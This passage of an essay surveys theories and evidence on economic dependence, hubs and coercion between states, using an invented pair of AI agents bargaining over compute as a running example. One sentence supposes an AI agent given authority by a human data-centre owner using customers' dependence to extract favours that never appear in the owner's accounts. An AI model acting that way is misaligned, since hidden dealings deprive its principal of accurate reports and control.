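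This makes the internet a less decisive test of Farrell and Newman's theory than it first appears. The theory predicts that a government without the right institutions cannot exclude others from a hub. But if the government didn't want to exclude them, the fact that it didn't is little evidence of whether it could have. The case of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, also suggests that formal powers are not always necessary. Stuster, citing Natasha Tusikov's chapter in a 2021 book on the theory, reports that payment companies stopped working with WikiLeaks after American pressure, and that it lost its web domain and its storage at Amazon. Private companies did what the government apparently had no power to order, although cutting off one organization is much easier than cutting off a country.

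### Do hubs lose their power over time?

Keohane and Nye had expected lopsided networks to even out. Nye (2002), in *US is Not the World's Hub*, accepted that the United States was central to many global networks but thought it misleading to picture it as a hub with everyone else as spokes. Europe and Japan were important alternatives in trade, and London, Frankfurt and Tokyo mattered alongside New York in finance. The United States was also vulnerable, for instance to financial crises that began abroad.

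Nye also argued that the networks themselves were changing. A hub is most powerful when there are *structural holes*, meaning gaps between other participants that only the hub can bridge. The internet gave those participants cheap ways to reach each other directly, so he expected the gaps to fill and the hub to lose power. He cited a projection that by 2003 there would be 60 million more internet users abroad than in the United States. In the ten-agent example, the agents would gradually build their own links until they no longer needed the clearing hub.

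Farrell and Newman reply that the most important networks have instead become more centralized. Newcomers joined the existing hubs, and each one made the hubs more attractive to the next. Judging by SWIFT and the big internet companies, they seem to be right about the period up to 2019. Nye's projection concerned the number of users, and a hub can become more powerful as its users spread around the world. A new Facebook user in Brazil added as much to the site's network effect as a new user in Ohio.

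This leaves open what happens over several decades, and Farrell and Newman limit their claim to a shorter period. China excluded the American internet companies and developed its own, but only by using state power on a scale few countries could match. Nye's point about mutual vulnerability also still holds, since a government that controls a hub may depend on others for something else.

### Where the theory applies

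Farrell and Newman recognise a limit to this power. If a commodity has many sellers and buyers need no special network to get it, nobody can cut them off. They give oil as an example. Electricity for AI agents may be similar where many generators compete, though whoever controls the line into a particular data centre may still be able to cut off its supply.

The line between markets and networks is not always clear. In her chapter of the 2021 book, Emily Meierding argues that the United States is central to the shipping and payment systems that the oil trade relies on, even though it does not dominate oil production. A buyer could therefore be unable to pay for oil even if dozens of sellers were willing to supply it.

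The main doubt raised in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* is how much a government gains by using a hub. Drezner (2020) argues there that hubs make coercion more common but not more successful. A government that controls one needs less help from allies and loses less of its own trade, and rivals find it very hard to offer the target another network. But a target can suffer badly and still refuse to give in, as Iran and Venezuela had done under the Trump administration's financial sanctions. In his chapter, Bruce Jentleson similarly criticizes Farrell and Newman for measuring the power a state has and giving too little attention to whether it gets what it wants.

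Russia's gas pipelines show that an obvious chokepoint may be a poor one. Russia had used them to pressure its neighbours since the 1990s, with uneven results. Drezner suggests that customers avoid relying too heavily on a network that a government visibly runs. Banks had less reason to be suspicious of SWIFT, which other banks had founded. Even US Treasury officials at first opposed using America's financial position for sanctions, because they thought it would do more harm than good. On this argument, the hubs that offer the most leverage are likely to be ones that people joined before anyone thought of using them as weapons.

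Drezner expects hubs to be fragile in fields where a new invention could replace them, and more secure where a competitor would have to spend enormous sums before it could open. A controller that expects its hub to be replaced may hesitate to use it, because coercion gives customers another reason to look for alternatives.

States can also coerce each other in networks without a dominant hub, but they tend to lose more by doing so. Florian David Bodamer and Kaija Schilde look at the American decision to remove Turkey from the programme that builds the F-35 fighter aircraft. Turkish companies made some of the parts, so the United States had to find other manufacturers, which likely cost more than $1.5 billion. The United States went ahead despite its own substantial exposure.

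These examples are so varied that the term "weaponized interdependence" could come to mean almost any use of economic pressure. Drezner warns that people already apply it to cases that have little to do with networks, and Farrell and Newman share the concern. A useful test is whether the coercing party controls something that others need to deal with *each other*. A country that stops buying its neighbour's wine doesn't meet this test, even if the growers suffer badly.

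Stuster thinks the book is unfair to earlier writers on interdependence, because Keohane had said that cooperation between states includes conflict and hard bargaining. He also worries that if countries responded to coercion by building separate networks, each would have less leverage over the others but also less to lose by fighting them.

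## How much can the stronger party extract?

At Hub's posted price of 30, User has 30 to lose from a break and Hub has only 2. But Hub announced that price without bargaining. If the two agents bargain, they will probably settle on a different price, which will also change what each stands to lose.

### A bargain between Hub and User

Economists often predict the outcome of a two-party bargain with a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the two outside options, 28 for Hub and 40 for User. Since the compute is worth 100 to User, any price between 28 and 60 leaves both agents at least as well off as they would be apart. Nash's solution is the price at which the product of their gains is largest:

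(price − 28) × (60 − price)

A price of 40 gives 12 × 20 = 240. A price of 44 gives 16 × 16 = 256, the highest of any price. Evenly splitting the surplus, the extra 32 that the deal creates, gives the same answer. Hub gets 28 + 16 = 44 and User keeps 40 + 16 = 56.

The even split assumes equal bargaining power, which depends partly on patience. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* points out that the party that needs a deal less could still be in more of a hurry. If Hub had a bill to pay tomorrow, it might accept a quarter of the surplus and sell at 36.

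The calculation also assumes that outside options affect the price, which they don't always do. In Muthoo's house sale, an outside offer of £58,000 to Aruna left the price at £60,000, because she had no reason to walk away for less. Similarly, if Hub and User earned nothing while they bargained and could bargain for as long as they liked, they would split the whole 100 and settle on 50, which is better for each than its alternative. The price of 44 applies when each agent uses its alternative during the talks, or when the talks could collapse for good at any moment. One of these conditions holds in the bargains that follow.

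### Hold-up

Now suppose User adapts its software to Hub's chips, and its outside option falls from 40 to 10. The surplus grows to 62 (100 − 28 − 10), but only because User's alternative got worse. Hub's half is 31, so the price rises to 59 (28 + 31). User keeps 41, which is 15 less than before, for the same compute from the same seller. This loss of 15 is the hold-up, and it is half of the 30 by which User's outside option fell because the two split the surplus evenly.

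An agent that foresees this may refuse to adapt, even if adapting would benefit the pair. Suppose the adaptation costs nothing and raises the value of the compute to User from 100 to 120. The surplus would be 82, the price 69, and User would keep 51. User keeps 56 without adapting, so it doesn't adapt, and the two agents give up an extra 20 a month. If Hub promised beforehand to charge 54 and kept to it, User would adapt and each agent would be 10 better off. But once User had adapted, Hub would have an incentive to renegotiate, so the promise is worth little unless something binds Hub to it.

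Countries may hold back for a similar reason. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) sketch a model in which producers choose what to make before anyone threatens them. If they expect a foreign power to threaten their trade, they shift some production home. The prospect of foreign aid changes their plans less, because aid raises what a country gets by complying without changing what it gets by refusing.

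### Wagner's objection

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued, against Hirschman and later Keohane and Nye, that asymmetric dependence does not give the less dependent party political influence. The bargain over price already reflects that party's advantage, so it has to give something up to get a political concession as well.

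At a price of 44, he seems to be right. Suppose Hub again threatens to drop User unless it gets User's customer list. Handing over the list would cost User 10, and the list is worth 4 to Hub. User would have 46 left if it complied and 40 if it went elsewhere. But Hub would lose 16 by dropping User, and the two agents settled on 44 when each could already threaten to leave. If Hub could get another 10 out of User, it would do better to ask for money, since the list is worth only 4 to it.

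If the list were worth 14 to Hub, Hub would get it but would have to pay for it. The trade adds 4 to the surplus, which the two agents split equally. Hub ends up with 46 and User with 58, so the price falls from 44 to 32. Hub has in effect bought the list for 12, and User is better off than it was before Hub asked.

The dependent party can buy influence on the same terms. User might want Hub to stop serving one of User's competitors, which would be worth 14 to User and cost Hub 10. User would then pay 56 instead of 44, and both would gain 2. This is why Wagner concluded that the possibility of influence doesn't depend on how lopsided the relation is or whom it favours. His result doesn't require an even split of the gains, only a bargain in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

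The posted price of 30 is not a bargain of that kind. Hub could still make User give up as much as 30, and an even bargain would have given Hub only 14 of that. If Hub can't raise its price, it may take the value in some other form, even a wasteful one. Hub now gains by demanding the list that is worth 4 to it, because it would have 34 instead of 30, and User would have 60. Both would do better if Hub dropped the demand and charged 37, but the fixed price prevents that.

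Hirschman's account fits this second case fairly well. When many private merchants trade at market prices, no one has bargained on behalf of either country, so a government that can interrupt the trade can still use the gains from it as leverage. Wagner likewise held that a large state gives up this leverage if it taxes its trade to get the best possible terms.

### When leverage survives

Despite the objection, a party still has leverage when the current terms are better for the other party than the other's alternatives would justify. Posted or regulated prices can create such terms, as can changes that come after a bargain. If User agrees to pay 44 and only then adapts to Hub's chips, User has 46 to lose until they renegotiate the price, while Hub still has 16 to lose. Hub could use that gap to ask for money or something else.

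It also matters who sets the price and who makes the demand. A human owner might fix a data centre's prices and let an AI agent decide which customers to serve first. The owner would give up some revenue, and the agent could use the customers' gains to get favours from them that never appear in the accounts.

If the stronger party gains more from a concession than the weaker party loses by making it, the stronger party will also get the concession, but by buying it. That is hardly coercion, since the weaker party ends up better off.

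Wagner acknowledged that his argument assumes both parties know each other's positions. Real parties often don't, and they also have to judge whether the other side would carry out a threat.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Carrying out an economic threat usually hurts both sides. A seller that stops selling has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price, so it may prefer to back down. A target that expects this will ignore the threat. At a price of 44, Hub would lose 16 a month by dropping User, which makes the threat rather hard to believe. The threat is more believable at a price of 30, where Hub would lose only 2 a month.

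Even a loss of 2 is a reason for Hub to back down if nobody else is watching. But suppose Hub has 19 other customers, and each gives it a favour worth 4 a month for fear of being dropped. If Hub kept serving User after a refusal, the others might stop too, and Hub would lose 76 a month. It would do better to drop User and take the loss of 2. Clayton and colleagues note that a country can gain credibility by threatening many others, and that accepting more harm today can signal a stronger commitment later. The effect depends on the other customers hearing what happened and believing Hub would treat them the same way. AI agents might also make threats credible with code the other side can inspect.

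If both sides knew everything relevant, the stronger party would hardly ever have to carry out a threat, because either the target would give in or the stronger party would not make the threat. The political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about war in 1995. War is costly, so rational countries should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They can still fail if they have different information or cannot commit to keeping a settlement.

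Suppose Hub doesn't know whether User has prepared its software for another supplier. At the posted price, an unprepared User would give up as much as 30 to stay, but a prepared one, with an outside option of 65, would give up only 5. Assume that whatever User gives up is worth the same amount to Hub. User would accept a demand for 5 whether or not it had prepared, while a demand for 30 gains Hub 30 if User is unprepared and loses Hub 2 if User is prepared and leaves.

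With a 25 percent chance that User is unprepared, the larger demand is worth 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 2 = 6 on average, which is more than 5. So Hub makes the larger demand even though it expects a break three times out of four. Each break wastes the surplus of 7 a month that the two agents could still have shared. To avoid a break, a prepared User would have to prove that it was prepared, perhaps by running some of its work on the other supplier's machines, because an unprepared User would have the same reason to say it was prepared.

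User can also misjudge Hub. If User wrongly thinks nobody else would rent Hub's machines, it will expect Hub to lose 30 instead of 2 from a break. It will then mistake the threat for a bluff, refuse, and lose its supplier.

### Dealing with each other again

Repeated dealing can also favour restraint. Suppose Hub could sell User's private data for a single gain of 50, after which User would find out and leave permanently. If Hub charges User 44 a month, it would then lose 16 in every later month. Hub will hold back if it values income a month from now at more than about 76 percent of the same income today, because at 76 percent the lost income is worth about 50 today.

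At a price of 30, the figure is about 96 percent, since Hub loses only 2 a month. So a customer that gets very good terms has a supplier with little reason to treat it well. A party that follows Hirschman's advice to offer a partner generous terms therefore has less reason to restrain itself. Hub also has less reason for restraint if it expects the relationship to end soon anyway.

Experiments with people suggest that repeated exchange can help in ways this calculation leaves out. *Commitment in exchange relations* reports three laboratory experiments that support a theory that frequent, successful exchanges arouse good feelings, and that people then tend to stay with a partner despite attractive alternatives, give small gifts and contribute to joint ventures. The theory predicts more of this when partners have equal power. In a later experiment, *Network structure and emotion in exchange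 relations* found that pairs with equal power grew closer through repeated exchange, while pairs with unequal power did not. However, a group identity shared by everyone in the network made central people exploit the others less.

Repetition may therefore have the least effect where dependence is most unequal. The form of exchange could matter too. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use their power less when they did each other favours without an agreed return, but its experiment supported the detailed predictions only in part. The proposed mechanism depends on human emotion, so it is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents, although the calculation about the 50 and the 16 does not rely on that mechanism.

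### Joining several threats

Hub has so far had only one thing to withhold. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, that can coordinate threats across several relations. In the model, a firm orders goods from its suppliers, takes delivery and then decides whether to pay. Courts can recover only part of an unpaid bill. A supplier's main protection is to stop dealing with anyone who cheats, so it accepts only orders small enough that the buyer would rather pay and keep the relation.

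Suppose User wants a loan, and no court would help the lender collect. If access to future loans is worth 50 to User, the lender can safely lend about 50, since User would default on a larger sum. User's future dealings with Hub are worth another 150, but they don't protect the lender if Hub would keep serving User after a default. If Hub and the lender agree that both will stop dealing with User if it cheats either of them, User would lose 200 by defaulting, so it can borrow about 200.

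The joint threat helps User by letting it make a promise that a lender will believe. Suppose the larger loan raises User's profits by 40. Whoever organised the joint threat can then extract concessions that cost User up to 40. If the demands cost more, User will go back to the smaller loan. Clayton and colleagues call this limit the hegemon's Micro-Power. In their model the demands also use up some of the 200, because User could break its word on the concessions as well as on the loan.

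Their main example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans to developing countries with sales of manufactured inputs. A country that defaulted on its loans would lose the inputs too, so it can borrow more than it otherwise could. China can take its share of the gain as a political concession, such as a refusal to recognise Taiwan. Someone who studied only the loans could easily misjudge both how safe they are and what China gets from them.

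This kind of power passes Wagner's test because both sides do better than they would without the concession. But in an extension of the model, the hegemon can also threaten to cut off any target that rejects its offer. Refusing then becomes worse than it was before the offer, so a target that accepts may still end up worse off than if the hegemon had left it alone.

Joint threats can also be much more powerful than the same threats made separately. Clayton and colleagues give a formula for what a country loses when a hegemon cuts off some of its inputs:

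loss = β ÷ (σ − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on those inputs, σ measures how easily it can replace them with others, and β measures how strongly output responds to total inputs. The loss is the fall in the natural logarithm of output. With σ at 5 and β at 0.8, losing inputs that make up half of its spending cuts the country's output by about 13 percent, and losing 90 percent of them cuts output by about 37 percent. If two suppliers each provide half, either can cut output by about 13 percent alone, but together they can stop production entirely. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about natural gas. Controlling one source gives little power because buyers can switch to gas from another, but a joint threat to cut off every source is very powerful.

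Another danger is that each target considers only its own costs. The United States pressed European firms to stop buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Clayton and colleagues treat this equipment as more useful to each firm as more firms use it, so each firm that gave it up made it less attractive to the rest, including firms the United States could not pressure.

Hub could do something similar. It might offer each customer a discount of 2 for one month to stop buying from a rival supplier. One customer's decision hardly affects the rival, so each accepts. Once all have accepted, the rival cuts back its service and every customer's outside option falls from 40 to 20. At the next negotiation the price rises from 44 to 54, which leaves each customer 10 a month worse off even though all of them agreed voluntarily.

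### Who can be left out?

The sociologist Richard Emerson arrived at much the same idea of dependence while studying small groups. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), A depends on B more if A badly wants what B controls, and less if A can easily get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Emerson insisted that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, since someone may dominate one partner and give way to another. Two parties who depend on each other heavily and equally have a great deal of power over each other, even though neither dominates.

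Emerson expected lopsided relations to be unstable. The weaker party can learn to want less, find another source, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. It can also get used to the demands, which makes them less painful but leaves it open to further demands.

Emerson's colleague Karen Cook and others tested the theory in a series of laboratory experiments, which *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews. In Cook and Emerson's 1978 experiment, everyone had the same number of possible partners. In one network all deals were equally valuable, and differences in earnings shrank until they were very small. In another, deals with the central person were worth more than deals among the others, and the central person kept earning more. Cook and Gillmore later let the two weak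 people in a network of three join forces against the strong one. The weak pair often did so, especially when the imbalance was severe, and the coalition then split the profits almost equally with the strong person.

Most later experiments follow a design from 1983. Researchers randomly assign people to positions in a network and let them negotiate how to divide a fixed number of points. Two people who fail to agree before time runs out get nothing from each other. In most of these networks, each person can complete only one deal per round.

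The simplest network is a row of three people. In each round, the person in the middle can deal with either end but not both, and the ends can deal only with the middle, so one end gets nothing. In experiments of this kind with 24 points to divide, the middle person ended up with about 23.

Nash's rule helps explain why. If neither side had an alternative, two people would split the 24 points evenly. But the middle person can take one end's offer of 12 to the other end and use it as an outside option. That leaves a surplus of 12, and the middle person gets half of it, for 18 in all. Taking the offer of 18 back to the first end yields 21, and further rounds yield 22.5 and then 23.25. Each offer improves the middle person's alternative, while the ends' alternative stays at zero.

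Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky found in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks* that people lowered their demands after being left out by more than they raised them after making a deal. The lopsided split therefore probably comes more from the fear of getting nothing among the people at the ends than from the ambition of the person in the middle.

A party at the centre of a network can still lack power, though. In 1988, Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed an index that predicts who has power in such networks. According to Centrality Zoo's *graph-theoretic power index (GPI)*, the index is the number of separate odd-length paths leading out from a position minus the number of even-length ones. A path of length one leads to a possible partner, which strengthens the position. A path of length two means that this partner has someone else to deal with,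 which weakens it. A path of length three means that this other party also has an alternative, which strengthens the position again.

In a row of three, the middle person scores 2 and each end scores 0. In a row of five, the scores from left to right are 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. The person in the centre has the highest betweenness, the measure that Farrell and Newman's theory stresses, but has no more power on this index than the people at the ends, because both of the centre's partners can turn to someone at an end who has nobody else. The people in the second and fourth positions have the advantage because they can leave others out and are never left out.

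Willer, Markovsky and their colleagues later separated strong-power networks, in which some people can take nearly everything, from weak-power networks, in which profits are more even. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) suggested, based on a theoretical analysis, that strong power arises where some people have only one possible partner and nobody's partners can deal with each other. Connecting the two ends of a row of three people removes both conditions, so anyone might be left out, including the person who was in the middle. Neuhofer and colleagues also report that power falls as a network gains connections.

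The exact split is harder to predict than which side it favors. Cook and Toshio Yamagishi developed Emerson's ideas into a theory in which two people settle where they depend on each other equally, much as Hub and User would each lose 16 at a price of 44. But when Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, this one came ninth, and a theory derived from the path-counting index came first. Wagner had expected asymmetric dependence to matter even less among many parties than between two. The experiments count against him on how people divide gains, but they don't test his main claim, because the participants bargained only over points and had no separate concessions to make.

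The experiments suggest that Hub's spare capacity could matter as much as its position. Suppose a second agent just like User wants the same compute, and Hub has room for only one. Each would pay up to 60 before turning to the next supplier, so they bid the price up towards 60, and the winner keeps little more than its outside option of 40. Hub gets almost the whole surplus, and it would lose almost nothing by dropping the winner because the other agent would take its place. If Hub had room for both, dropping one would cost it 16 a month, and each could insist on keeping 44.

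## What has lopsided dependence done between states?

Hub and User are invented, so their example can show what follows from a set of assumptions but not how often real parties behave that way. There is far more evidence about states, and economists and political scientists have used records of trade, diplomacy and war to study whether lopsided trade led to concessions, fighting or neither.

### Measuring power from trade

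Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested Hirschman's theory on trade between about 200 countries from 2001 to 2021. Their measure starts from what one country buys from another. A good counts for more if buyers can't easily switch to another country's version of it. Liu and Yang judge this by the good's trade elasticity, a number that is high when buyers switch readily after a change in price. For each group of goods, they take the share of country A's total imports that comes from B, divide it by the elasticity, and add up the results:

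A's dependence on B = Σ (share of A's imports ÷ trade elasticity)

B's power over A = A's dependence on B − B's dependence on A

Suppose A gets 20 percent of its imports from B, all of it machinery with an elasticity of 2, and B gets 20 percent of its imports from A, all of it clothing with an elasticity of 5. Although the shares are equal, A's dependence is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 and B's is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, so B has a power of 10 − 4 = 6 over A.

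Liu and Yang had no record of concessions, so they counted contacts between governments. They took about 6.7 million events, such as requests for meetings, offers of mediation and diplomatic protests, from a database that scans newspapers. They left violent and military events out of their main analysis. The average pair of countries had about 14 contacts a year, though 43 percent of pairs had none.

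Lopsided dependence should lead to more contact between states if opening talks has a cost. In a 2024 draft, Liu and Yang model a dispute in which that cost is fixed and falls on the government that opens the talks. If A would lose 10 from a break and B would lose 4, an even split of the surplus has A concede 3 to avoid it, so B will open talks if the cost is below 3. Two evenly matched countries would expect to gain nothing from each other, so neither would open talks. In the model, merchants settle the terms of trade before the governments bargain, which leaves the kind of gap that Wagner's objection assumes does not exist.

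The results fit this prediction. Liu and Yang compared each pair of countries with itself over time, so that permanently friendly or hostile pairs could not distort the estimate. When the gap in dependence within a pair grew by one standard deviation, a fairly large change for that pair, contacts rose by 38.4 percent the following year, or by 18.8 percent measured at the median. The estimate accounts for changes in total trade and in the difference in size between the two economies.

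Contacts might also cause trade, so Liu and Yang repeated the test using changes in dependence that neither country could easily have arranged. For example, if Germany's share of the world machinery market grows, a country that already bought a lot of machinery in the late 1990s becomes more dependent on Germany, whatever the state of their diplomacy. These changes in dependence also led to more contact. The effect was larger for complex products and for goods that are hard to replace, and it varied so widely between groups of goods that the average is only a rough guide to any one of them. A threat to stop selling seemed to matter about twice as much as a threat to stop buying. This fits a little poorly with Hirschman's own example, since much of Germany's hold over Bulgaria came from buying its tobacco.

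The main weakness of Liu and Yang's evidence is that contact between governments doesn't show that either one conceded anything. In 2011, after the gap in dependence between Japan and Thailand had widened, Thailand's prime minister asked Japan to give her exiled brother a visa. That counts as engagement, but it is hard to tell who was using leverage on whom. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they can't observe what would have happened without the contacts, so they can't tell who gained from them. Their findings are good evidence that governments respond to lopsided dependence, but much weaker evidence that the stronger side gets its way.

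By their measure, the United States has less power than its economy's size would suggest, and China has more. American power is greatest over other countries in the Americas and over allies such as Japan and Australia. China has a lot of power over India, Vietnam and parts of East Africa and South America, and its power over most countries grew between 2000 and 2021. Neither has much power over the other, although Yang told the Harvard Gazette that the balance now favours China. He also said that China has power over each European Union member separately, but that the EU would have power over China if it acted as one country. The weak parties in Emerson's theory could similarly gain by joining forces.

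Such gaps seem to be normal. *Political Power in International Trade* (2026) simulated 9,480 breaks in trading relations, using 2022 data on which industries supply which others. The losses were strongly one-sided, and a core of countries could do much more harm to countries on the periphery than it would suffer in return.

Governments also seem to rearrange their trade when they expect trouble. Liu and Yang studied close elections between 2012 and 2018 that brought a new party to power, because such elections tended to reverse a country's friendships and hostilities. When an election in country A worsened its relations with country B by one standard deviation, B's power over A rose enough to move a typical pair from the median to the 85th percentile. B did this mainly by buying less from A, which suggests it was trying to reduce its own exposure more than to increase A's, as Hirschman's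 second thoughts would predict. The effect disappeared when Liu and Yang measured trade in money instead of shares, so it is less secure than the finding about contacts.

### Does trade keep the peace?

Montesquieu's claim was about war, and a rise in meetings and protests falls far short of war. Political scientists have mostly studied *militarized disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They disagreed sharply in the 1990s about whether trade makes these disputes less likely.

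*Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) examined pairs of countries between 1870 and 1938. The data covered 14,341 pair-years (one pair observed for one year), including 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely. The risk was greatest when dependence was extreme, whether lopsided or mutual. Barbieri found no effect on wars, but with so few wars in the data, she could have missed even a substantial effect.

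John Oneal and Bruce Russett reached the opposite conclusion in *The Kantian Peace* (1999). Using data from 1885 to 1992, they found that trade substantially reduced the risk of disputes, as did democracy and membership of international organizations. They divided the trade between two countries by each country's GDP and judged the pair by the lower figure, reasoning that the less dependent country is freer to start a fight. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Liberal Peace*, found that trade had a powerful effect among neighbouring countries, which are especially prone to fight.

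Much of the disagreement comes from what each side divided by. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each trade 20 with the same neighbour:

| | GDP | Total trade | Trade with neighbour | Share of total trade | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2% |
| Closed country | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 2% |

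Barbieri measured dependence as a partner's share of a country's total trade. If two countries would lose the same fraction of their economies when trade with a partner stopped, the one less open to trade would look far more dependent on this measure. In *Measure for Measure*, Gartzke and Li (2003) showed that countries with high scores on it tend to be less open to trade. When they tested both measures on the same kind of data, trade with a partner was associated with more disputes when measured as a share of total trade, but with fewer when measured as a share of GDP. Barbieri's finding may therefore partly reflect that closed countries fight more.

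Neither figure fully measures the exposure that matters for leverage, because neither accounts for how easily a country could replace its partner. Liu and Yang account for this, but they divide by total imports, as Barbieri did with total trade, so their measure could also make a closed economy look dependent. Comparing each pair of countries only with its own past removes most of this problem, unless a country opened or closed its economy during the period.

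Results also depend on which pairs of countries a study includes. Most pairs are far apart, trade little and have no means of fighting each other. They are peaceful for reasons unrelated to trade, so including thousands of them can hide an effect among countries that might go to war. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, found no relation between trade and peace when they applied their critics' methods to all pairs from 1950 to 1992. When they kept only neighbours and pairs that included a major power, where most disputes occur, trade reduced the risk of conflict. They also found no evidence that lopsided trade increased it. The smaller group is probably better for testing whether dependence restrains parties that could otherwise hurt each other.

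A harder problem is that friendly countries trade more because they are friendly. In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using the spread of air freight. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres, but the direct air route is less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made much less difference to their trade. Better aircraft therefore increased trade between some pairs of countries much more than others, for reasons unrelated to their politics. Using data from 1962 to 2014, Feng and colleagues found that the added trade made conflict less likely and less intense.

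According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the study's authors co-wrote, doubling the trade between two countries reduces the probability of military conflict by roughly 30 percent, for example from 2 percent in a given year to 1.4 percent. A second test, based on the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, gave the same result. This is the best evidence so far that Montesquieu was right on average. But it concerns the amount of trade, and an average can hide pairs whose lopsided trade had a different effect. CSIS accepts Hirschman's argument that such trade gives one side leverage.

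Some later work tries to explain when the average pattern doesn't hold. Gartzke (2016) argues in *The complex structure of commercial peace contrasting trade interdependence, asymmetry, and multipolarity* that economic ties can either deter military violence or replace it. A government that can hurt a rival by stopping trade has less need to send troops, so the same dependence could produce fewer battles and more economic threats. *Microchips and sneakers* finds that the peaceful effect of trade can fade as a weaker state becomes better able to exploit its gains from trade. This is an example of Hirschman's supply effect, since microchips can strengthen an army in a way that sneakers can't.

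If trade both restrains governments and gives them leverage, reducing it will weaken both effects. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) estimate in *The Fragmentation Paradox* that thirty years of growing dependence on China have made disputes with it more costly for the United States. Cutting that dependence could reduce the concessions the United States must make to keep the peace, but it could also raise the risk of escalation, since both countries would have less to lose from a fight.

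### Shared dependence on Russian gas

A comparison of Ukraine, Bulgaria and Germany suggests that Russia's gas trade with Europe before 2022 gave it less power than one would expect from the import figures, because its customers' interests were tied to one another. The trade had seemed ideal for Hirschman's influence effect, since fixed pipelines connected one very large seller to many buyers, several of which could not have replaced the gas quickly.

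Ukraine needed Russian gas, but the pipelines carrying that gas to much of the rest of Europe crossed Ukraine. When Russia halted deliveries through Ukraine for about two weeks in January 2009, customers further west lost their gas too, and Russia lost their payments. Bulgaria suffered badly, although Russia had no quarrel with it.

Bulgaria bought nearly all its gas from Russia and would have been in a very weak position alone, but as a member of the European Union it shared the problem with much larger customers. After 2009 the EU supported new pipeline links between its members, which gave countries like Bulgaria better alternatives to Russian supply. Membership could also counter Russian influence. In 2014 Bulgaria stopped work on South Stream, a pipeline that Russia badly wanted, after the EU objected to it.

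Germany was exposed too, but Russia needed German money. The supply effect was weaker than it seemed because the revenue that strengthened the Russian state came from customers it might have wanted to threaten. Russia could still gain influence indirectly, through firms and politicians with an interest in the trade, broadly in line with Hirschman's idea of vested interests.

In April 2022, Russia cut off gas to Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. By early September it had also stopped sending gas through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany. Germany had bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. Prices rose enormously, but Germany found other suppliers, used less gas and kept supporting Ukraine. In Keohane and Nye's terms, it was highly sensitive but less vulnerable than many people had feared. However, Germany could afford expensive replacements, and a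 poorer country that bought the same share of its imported gas from Russia might have had to give in.

### How often do threats and sanctions work?

Governments rely on economic pressure more than they did a decade ago. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui built a monthly measure of hostility between countries from news reports, separating fighting and military threats from sanctions and ordinary diplomatic quarrels. Giving more weight to pairs of countries that trade more, they found that the share of hostility involving sanctions had nearly doubled over the past decade.

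The best-known count of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, found that about a third succeeded at least in part. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning side wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 of these successes and accepted only five. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

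Both figures probably understate what economic leverage can do, because they are based only on sanctions that governments imposed and leave out the easiest targets, which give in to the threat alone. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries, and 50 give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 50, and ten of those give in later. Someone who counted only the imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20 percent, although the government got what it wanted in 60 cases out of 100. In Liu and Yang's model, the governments always reach a bargain and sanctions never happen, so such a count would miss every case in which leverage worked.

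Clifton Morgan and his colleagues tried to correct for this with a dataset of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that also includes threats. Counts that include threats tend to find more successes, but they still miss private threats and targets that gave way before anyone threatened them. They can also overstate success, because a government may make threats mostly over small matters on which it expects to win. The historical success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much leverage a given difference in exposure provides.

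### China's rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it. China used this position against Japan in 2010, halting rare-earth exports during a dispute over fishing waters. By Liu and Yang's figures, Japan relied on China for about 87 percent of its critical minerals.

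In early April 2025, the United States announced large new tariffs on Chinese goods. China responded with tariffs of its own and began requiring exporters to get a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths. By the middle of the month, American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods had reached 125 percent.

The licences soon caused shortages. Exports of rare-earth magnets fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, about a quarter of the amount a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. The United States and China had agreed in Geneva on 12 May to reduce their tariffs for 90 days, but the United States complained that licences were still coming too slowly. It restricted sales of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts to China. After talks in London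 in June, the United States eased those restrictions and China approved more licences. Magnet exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes that month, still well below the level a year earlier.

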